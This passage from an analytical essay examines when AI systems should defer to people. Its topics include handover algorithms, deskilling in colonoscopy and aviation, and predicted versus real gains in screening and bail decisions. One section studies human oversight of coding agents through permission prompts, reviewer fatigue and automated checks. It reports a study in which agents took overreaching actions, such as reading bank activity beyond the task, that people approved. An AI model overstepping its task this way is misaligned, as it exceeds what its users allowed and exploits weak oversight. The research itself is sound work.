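The algorithms that decide when to switch take some account of this. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues give their algorithm the task of minimising the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \big[\, h(s_t, a_t) + k(d_t) + w(d_{t-1} \to d_t) \,\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $d_t$ is whoever is in control. The first term is the harm the action does, such as hitting an obstacle. The second is a penalty for having $d_t$ act, and the third is a penalty for switching control, included because each switch adds to the human's mental load.

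They call the model a two-layer decision process because at each step the algorithm first chooses who acts, and that party then picks an action with probability $p_d(a \mid s)$. The action determines the chances of each possible next state. These probabilities are unknown at the start, so the algorithm counts what each party has done in each state and plans with the most favourable values consistent with those counts. This leads it to try options for which it has little data. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its total shortfall against the best switching policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

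Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume in their proof that $p_d(a \mid s)$ is independent of switching, so a human in a given state acts the same way whether they have been in control all along or have just looked up. They state this in a footnote, adding that their results could extend to people who change smoothly enough, and acknowledge in their conclusion that real people often violate the assumption. Their experiments couldn't expose the problem because the simulated driver steers by a noisy look at the three squares of road ahead, and so has no earlier knowledge to lose.

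Suppose an AI agent is reorganising a company's customer database in 40 steps, and it reaches a decision that it gets right 80% of the time. People who have carried out all the earlier steps themselves get it right 90% of the time. Each earlier step had a 2% chance of involving a choice that affects this decision but doesn't show on the screen, and someone who doesn't know about such a choice is right only 40% of the time.

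If the person takes over at step 3, they have missed two steps. The chance that they have missed nothing important is $0.98^2$, or 96%, so their accuracy is $0.96 \times 90\% + 0.04 \times 40\% = 88\%$. At step 30 they have missed 29 steps, so that chance falls to $0.98^{29}$, or about 56%, and their accuracy falls to 68%.

| | Handover at step 3 | Handover at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy in the old records | 90% | 90% |
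| Human accuracy after the handover | 88% | 68% |
| Machine accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted gain from handing over (points) | 10 | 10 |
| True gain (points) | 8 | −12 |

The screen looks the same in both cases, so an algorithm that assumes a person's actions depend only on the current state predicts a gain of 10 points each time. It hands over at both steps, but should do so only at step 3.

A fixed switching cost can't correct this. If the cost is below 10 points of accuracy, the algorithm still hands over at both steps, and if it is higher, the algorithm hands over at neither. Learning from experience doesn't help either if the algorithm pools its observations by state. With equal numbers of early and late handovers, it would estimate human accuracy in this state at about 78%. Because that is below the machine's 80%, the algorithm would eventually stop handing over and lose the 8 points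 available at step 3.

Adding the number of missed steps to the state would work in principle, but the algorithm would need separate observations for each number. The driving game used by Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues has about 1,900 states and lasts ten steps, so recording how long the machine has been in control could make the number of states several times larger. Even without this addition, they ran the game for 20,000 episodes.

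People can also catch up by reading what the machine did. In the database example, someone who studied all 29 missed steps might get back to 90%. Switching to a human would then mostly add reading time, and it would still add more at step 30 than at step 3. A driver taking over at 110 kilometres an hour has no time to review what the car did.

Straitouri and colleagues went further by simulating a driver who changes at the moment of switching. Their human normally notices other cars but overlooks them for one time step after taking control, while the machine can't recognise stones. In one illustration, a comparison method with a fixed machine hands control to the human to avoid a stone, and the human, still overlooking cars, drives too close to a car. Their own method, which had continued to train during switching, kept the machine in control at that point. It outperformed the comparison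 method overall in this scenario, although the two had done about equally well when the simulated human didn't change.

This is a good argument for training under the new regime, but it is less useful as a guide to how much training real people would have to provide. The second stage of training in this scenario used 200,000 episodes, which no driver could supply. The lapse also lasts one step however long the machine has been driving, so the simulated human would be equally prepared at step 3 and step 30.

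### Permission prompts from AI agents

People who supervise coding agents face most of these conditions at once. Many agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file, so the developer monitors a mostly reliable machine, often while doing other work, and has to judge a single step in a long task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this to the older research on automation and describes developers as becoming "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

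Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it partly to "approval fatigue".

An approval rate of 97% could also result from careful supervision. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A careful developer who rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless actions that they would rather do differently, approves 97%. Another developer who rejects 30 prompts at random has the same approval rate but lets nearly all the harmful actions through.

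It is also hard to say which prompts people should reject. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires with each request, reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Users also see different prompts because they can turn some off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, so approval rates for different users cover different mixtures of actions.

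Users do push back in other situations. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although they presumably reject some of them to get changes rather than because they think the plan is dangerous. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 77% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. But only 48% said they read requests carefully in general, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may well have understated their own carelessness.

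People who are careful in one part of a job may not be careful in another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company would learn little about how well its developers review approval prompts from records of how well they review code.

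### Tests with planted errors

To measure how well people supervise, researchers need actions they know to be wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

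The fall resembles a vigilance decrement, but the published figures allow other explanations. People who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The figures also lack a matching rate for harmless commands that testers rejected, so we can't tell whether testers had stopped noticing danger or had become more reluctant to reject commands. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default, auto mode, in which an automated check reviews most actions instead of the user.

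That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. By these figures, the testers caught about 15% of the 937 commands that the check blocked and about 5% of the 116 that it missed. If a company wanted people to catch what the automated check misses, the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% would overstate what they add.

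Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people miss errors. Each of 36 participants supervised an agent through six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

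Other tasks in the same experiment had defects that made the tests fail visibly, which let the researchers see whether a failure made people more alert. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the finding that people watch unsteady automation more closely, and it suggests that the effect wears off quickly. The evidence is fragile, though, because only six people contributed those 11 tasks. Fading alertness also doesn't explain why the rate fell so far below that of participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round, who fixed about 39% of hidden defects.

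People can approve actions they shouldn't even when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of only 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the day's goals required, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Such actions look helpful, so someone may read the request carefully and still approve it.

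### How supervision changes with experience

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so in more than 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary of the study.

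Experienced users seem to be moving from checking every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. It is unclear whether they supervise better. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one, but those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default that never suited them. Users who reach hundreds of sessions are also self-selected, since they liked working with the agent enough to continue.

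Following the same reviewers over time avoids some of these problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code changes submitted by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. Changes in how much effort reviewers put into their comments favour habituation over earned trust. But if the agents were improving over the same period, their code would also have needed less comment, and reviewers would have been right to approve more of it.

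Auto mode is a deferral policy. The automated check decides about most actions, and the agent returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users will see far fewer prompts than the 1,053 testers did, and a larger share of those prompts will be ones the user should refuse. That could make users more alert than the testers, but they will have followed less of the agent's work when a prompt arrives, like the person who takes over the database at step 30. Anthropic's 13.6% is the logged accuracy of people who were clicking through every prompt without auto mode, so it could be too high or too low for people who use it.

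## Loss of skill over months of automation

Most of the changes described so far can appear on a person's first day working with automation, and many would disappear if the automation were removed. Loss of skill takes longer, so a clinic could run a careful three-month trial, find that its radiologists are as accurate as their earlier records indicate, and still overestimate their accuracy for the following year.

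When the clinic's model clears 700 of 1,000 scans, the radiologists get less practice and see fewer of the healthy scans from which they learn what normal variation looks like. They also get less feedback, because a radiologist who reads every scan will eventually hear about some of the cancers they missed but learns nothing from scans they never saw. Experienced staff can then lose skill, and trainees can fail to acquire it. Radiologists can also lose knowledge that the model lacks, even if their average accuracy doesn't fall.

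### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days but not others, so the same doctors kept doing unaided procedures.

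In the three months before doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both periods, doctors were missing them in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

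The study compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the procedure barely changed the result.

Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. But their total workload may have risen much less than that, because the extra procedures filled slots that screening had used.

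The detection rate on days with AI fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had AI, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A loss of skill could still explain the figure if this AI helped much less than usual. A change in patients or workload explains it more simply, since it would lower detection on days with and without AI.

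Anyone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would have credited the AI with a gain of 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided groups had also been using it.

The speed of the fall is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to drift much in a few months, so the passage of time can't explain the result. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers' explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still had the ability, and their performance might recover quickly.

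In a letter in the same journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less at what the tool does well and give more attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This could be worthwhile while the AI is on, but it doesn't help patients when it is off. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

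### Two studies that found no decline

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies tested for a similar effect and didn't find it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

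| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. However, the confidence interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of experience between those phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

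Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be real but temporary. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to deferral, since people decide the deferred cases while the machine still handles the rest.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. Researchers analysed 4,712 procedures, matched so that patients with and without AI were similar. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas from the start. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that it involved a single centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers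 of the AI. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, but there were no inexperienced doctors in that study.)

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, reports that in the Japanese data the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI, where doctors also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. For distraction alone to explain the difference in cancer rates, doctors using AI would have had to miss more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. It seems more likely that the matching missed something and that sicker patients ended up in rooms without AI. That would weaken comparisons between rooms with and without AI more than it would weaken the trend over time.

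The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still inspected every patient themselves. A deferral policy takes cases away from doctors, which should reduce practice more than marks on a screen do. But the remaining cases are harder and may contain more disease, so each one might be better practice than another healthy scan. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots can now spend most of a career flying with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged 17,844 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator.

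The 16 pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and its steering guidance switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning a landing by two nautical miles or more.

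The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter without warning. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

The more often pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills by paying attention to what the automation does. That is plausible, but inattentive pilots may have been worse at navigating to begin with.

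The study has no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can't show that anyone's skill declined. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues makes a decline more believable. Pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly.

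Radiologists might retain more of their skill than content moderators after months of automation, because reading a scan is partly a trained habit of looking. Working out what an ambiguous post means depends more on deliberate reasoning.

### People who learn the job alongside the machine

Logged accuracy comes from people who trained before the machine arrived. As they leave, people who learned with it will replace them.

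Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest for debugging, the skill they would need to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

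Participants without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors helped them learn. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may come from the people rather than from how they used the assistant. They also took the quiz only minutes later, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasts.

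*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. The first phase lets researchers allow for differences in starting ability, but people who ask for help may also learn more slowly.

Ordinary work records are poor evidence of whether people are losing skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and linked them to contests that ban AI. Yao notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work after acquiring very different amounts of skill, depending on whether they used AI alongside practice or instead of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses the term "stock–formation gap" for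 the general problem that data from everyday AI use are much better evidence of the skills people already have than of whether they are forming new ones. Accuracy at a clinic whose senior radiologists read all the deferred scans could therefore hold steady for years, then drop sharply when they retire.

### Knowledge that the machine lacks

Deferring to a human improves accuracy only when the human is right and the machine is wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", the knowledge that people have and the AI lacks. In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. In simulations based on those experiments, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

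A group can become less accurate even as each of its members becomes more accurate. Suppose three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three start copying a machine that is right 85% of the time, each improves by five percentage points, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls to 85%.

This can happen without anyone forgetting anything. Someone who abandons a correct answer because the machine disagrees may still give that answer when working alone, and Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups. Over months, though, people could lose the knowledge itself. Radiologists learn how a new scanner renders healthy tissue by looking at healthy scans, and the clinic's model clears most of those. This loss of knowledge is an extrapolation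 from experiments on advice, which did not measure it.

### When new decisions become the next training data

A clinic could re-estimate its policy every year from recent decisions. Those decisions reflect how radiologists perform under automation, but they include no human answers for the scans that the model now clears. If the clinic also retrains its model on radiologists' decisions without checking which were right, the model will learn any new mistakes the radiologists make.

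The model by Sühr and colleagues, an application of performative prediction, describes a loop of this kind. A firm trains a machine to copy its staff's decisions, shows them the machine's recommendations, and trains the next version on the decisions they then make. Let $u_t$ be the machine's true quality in round $t$, which the firm can't observe, and let $g(u)$ be the quality of people's decisions when they work with a machine of quality $u$. If each new version copies people perfectly, then

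$$u_{t+1} = g(u_t).$$

A stable point is a machine quality $u$ at which $g(u) = u$. People who work with a machine of this quality make it neither better nor worse on average, so every later version performs equally well. Quality rises until it reaches a stable point if people always improve on the machine, and falls until it reaches one if they always do worse.

There can be several stable points, and the machine's starting quality determines which one the firm reaches. Suppose doctors are right 84% of the time with a machine that is right 80% of the time, but only 66% of the time with a machine that is right 70% of the time, because its bad advice misleads them. A firm whose machine starts at 80% moves up to 84% in the next round, while a firm whose machine starts at 70% drops to 66%. The second firm may not notice the decline, because it judges its machine by how well it matches the doctors,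 and the match is equally good at good and bad stable points.

In the knapsack experiment, participants had three minutes per puzzle to choose among 18 items. Different groups saw recommendations worth, on average, between 72% and 92% of the best possible value. People who saw the worst recommendations achieved 89.4%, a large improvement on what they were shown. People who saw the best recommendations achieved 92.6%, an improvement of about half a point that could have been chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at around 92%. People with no recommendations achieved 90.9%, so the process would end only slightly above where unaided people began.

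The stable point would have been higher if people had never submitted an answer worse than the recommended one. As the recommendations improved, people followed them more often, but those who didn't follow them were also more likely to submit a worse answer. Larger bonuses made no detectable difference, although the researchers tested them only on people working without recommendations.

No participant went through successive rounds, and the machines had learned from optimal solutions instead of from people's answers. The experiment therefore estimates $g$ at one moment, and the model assumes that $g$ never changes. If people lose skill by relying on recommendations, $g$ falls over time, and the stable point can fall too.

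### A decline of one point a quarter

In the 1,000-case example, people start at 82% on the 200 deferred scans and the machine is right on 70% of them. Suppose that human accuracy on those scans falls by one point every quarter while the machine's stays the same. After $q$ quarters, the gain over the machine alone, in percentage points, is

$$0.2 \times (12 - q).$$

| Time since deployment | Human accuracy on the 200 | Gain over machine alone (points) |
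|---|---|---|
| Start | 82% | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 78% | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 74% | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 70% | 0 |
| 4 years | 66% | −0.8 |

Deferring to radiologists stops improving accuracy after three years. If the clinic handles 1,000 cases a quarter, it gets 156 extra correct answers over that time instead of the 288 predicted from the logs. It should stop deferring sooner if radiologists' time is expensive. A clinic that needs radiologists to be at least four points more accurate than the machine to justify their salaries reaches that limit after two years. If the machine also improved by half a point a quarter on these scans, deferring would stop improving accuracy after two years.

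A trial covering only the first six months would miss the decline. Radiologists would average 81.5% accuracy on 400 deferred scans, and chance alone could easily move that figure by three points either way.

After three years of automation, the clinic probably can't return to the 88% accuracy it had when radiologists read everything, because the radiologists have lost some of their skill.

The one-point rate is invented, and none of the studies above provides a real one. The Polish detection rate fell by six points within months, but the Norwegian study found no significant fall. A steady decline is also a simplification. If accuracy levelled off at 76%, deferral would still bring half the predicted gain.

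Re-estimating the policy can speed up the decline. Suppose the 200 scans divide into an easier half, where the machine is right 78% of the time, and a harder half, where it is right 62% of the time, and people are equally accurate on both. After a year, human accuracy has fallen to 78%, no better than the machine's on the easier half, so the clinic gives that half to the machine. Its radiologists now read half as many scans. If their accuracy then falls by two points a quarter instead of one, two years later it is 62%, no better than the machine's on the harder half.

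If the radiologists had kept reading all 200 scans, they would be at 70% on the harder half, still eight points better than the machine. This would not have lowered overall accuracy during those two years, because their better answers on the harder half would have made up for worse ones on the easier half. The clinic's estimate at the end of the first year correctly measured its radiologists' accuracy, but it did not include the value of the practice they got from the hundred easier scans.

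## Predicted gains compared with results after deployment

Each of these mechanisms could make a prediction from old records wrong. To find out how often such predictions are wrong, we need cases with both a published prediction and a later measurement of the result. There are only a handful, and in nearly all of them the machine advises people instead of taking over some of their cases.

An advisory system's gains can disappear in ways that a deferral system's can't, because it gains nothing on a case unless someone takes the advice. In a deferral system, the machine's answer is final on the cases it keeps, so people can't undo that part of the gain.

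### Computer-aided mammography

American radiologists began using computer-aided detection in the late 1990s. The software marks suspicious regions on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) estimated its value from old films in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*. They studied 427 cancers found at screening in women who had an earlier mammogram on file. A panel judged that 115 of the earlier mammograms should have led to a recall, and the software marked the cancer on 89 of those. If the 115 are counted as misses, radiologists had found 427 of 542 cancers, or 79%. If they had acted on every correct mark, they would have found 516, or 95%.

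This calculation counts every cancer the software marks as found. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth.

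*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists were familiar with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms each way, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. These results address two possible objections to earlier findings, that radiologists were still learning to use the software and that it worked on film.

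That six-point difference is the closest thing in this literature to a measurement of $\delta$, since it compares the same people reading with and without the software. But nobody randomised which mammograms they read with it, and the facilities that had it may have differed in other ways. The original 16-point prediction also used an unusual denominator, cancers that a panel could see in hindsight, so a shortfall against it reflects both a change of measure and a change in behaviour.

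The software's false marks are probably a large part of the explanation. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier British study in which computer-aided detection produced 1.59 false marks per case. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist sees roughly 300 false marks for every woman who has it. It is therefore sensible to dismiss marks quickly, but a radiologist who does so will sometimes dismiss a real cancer.

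The same kind of software did better in a less demanding test. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reports a British trial in which one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it found 199.

### Colonoscopy aids in trials and in routine use

Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy also only advises the doctor. In *New artificial intelligence system*, Hassan and colleagues (2020) tested one such product on recorded videos, and it marked 337 of 338 polyps. But doctors had already found and removed all of those polyps, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software finds polyps that doctors miss.

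Trials with real patients still showed a gain. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients when using the software and 35.9% when working without it. Several studies of routine use found no such gain. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance in a Pragmatic Implementation Trial* (Ladabaum and colleagues, 2023) reported a detection rate of 41.8% before an American centre introduced the software and 40.1% after. At an Israeli centre, Levy and colleagues (2022) found a rate of 35.2% without the software and 30.3% with it.

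Patel and colleagues (2024) pooled eight non-randomised studies in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* and found that detection was 11% higher in relative terms with the software, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 28% higher. The interval includes both no effect and the 24% relative gain from the trials, so it would be too strong to conclude that the benefit vanishes outside trials.

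The prediction came from watching real doctors use the software, so if it failed, the cause was not an assumption that human accuracy stays fixed. Doctors in a trial know that their adenoma detections are being counted and whether the software is on. They may inspect the bowel more carefully for a few weeks than they would for years. Patients in a trial also differ from those on a waiting list. A loss of unaided skill, as in the Polish study, could also have inflated the benefit in some trials.

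### Judges and risk scores

In American courts, the predicted gains came from simulations in which an algorithm replaced the judge. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York bail decisions to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. They estimated that jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk could cut such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures.

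Nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. As a check, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm jail more of them until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. This method needs no guesses about people already in jail, but it assumes that the algorithm's ranking decides every case. The researchers recognised that in practice judges could override the algorithm.

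In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed their practice at first, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the effect faded as they returned to old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial did not fall.

Virginia courts used a risk score in sentencing to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But neither overall imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably, partly because judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, whom the score rates as high risk.

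These results show how much a simulation leaves out when it assumes that judges will follow the algorithm, but they don't show that the New York estimate was wrong. The states used simpler scores than the New York algorithm, under different laws, and Virginia's score concerned a different decision. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may have understood the risk and thought youth a reason for mercy, in which case the departure from the score isn't an error of prediction. The results have limited bearing on deferral, because if the machine had released low-risk defendants on its own authority and sent judges only the rest, judges could not have overridden those releases. The question would then have been how well judges decided the remaining cases.

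### Decision referral in German breast screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to predict how well an AI would screen mammograms if it deferred some of them to a radiologist. The AI scores each mammogram, labels the lowest-scoring ones normal and the highest-scoring ones suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. At two German sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist had found 87.2% of the cancers with a specificity of 93.4%. The AI alone found 84.6% with a specificity of 91.3%. The simulated combination found 89.8% with a specificity of 94.3%, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms.

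The simulation used radiologists' logged decisions for the referred mammograms and assumed that radiologists would accept the AI's answer on all the others. Leibig and colleagues wrote that this assumption let them avoid "hypothesising about and accounting for human–AI interactions".

A German screening study, PRAIM, then followed a commercial version of the system at 12 sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

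This result is much better than the simulation's rise from 87.2% to 89.8%, which is only 3% in relative terms. Most of the discrepancy comes from the simulation's records rather than from radiologists' behaviour. The records contained only cancers that screening had found, and every woman in German screening has two readers, so they couldn't show the AI catching a cancer that both readers had missed. For a programme with double reading, the best possible prediction from those records was therefore no gain in detection.

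The deployed system also didn't really defer, because radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI tagged those it would have cleared as "normal". If the radiologist saw nothing wrong in one of those it rated most suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious region and prompted a second look. Showing the alert only after an independent reading was meant to limit automation bias.

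The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all such alerts. In the study they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, or 48%, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The safety net could therefore account for most of the extra detection, though it may account for less because a second reader would presumably have caught some of the 204 anyway. Only follow-up will show whether the rejected alerts included many cancers.

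#### How radiologists chose when to use the AI

For each mammogram, radiologists in PRAIM could choose between the AI viewer and their old software, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the old software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom all four images together, and it didn't display colleagues' annotations properly when a case went to a joint meeting.

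As a result, the mammograms read with AI contained less cancer than the others, and Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis. They reweighted the data to compare readings by the same pairs of radiologists with the same AI tag. Before that correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of under 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction. The correction is reasonable, and the result held under many alternative versions of it. A placebo test, which should have found no effect, gave 0.8%, but its confidence interval extended to 11.6%, so it can't exclude a substantial remaining bias. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system, and Vara updated the AI models three times during the study.

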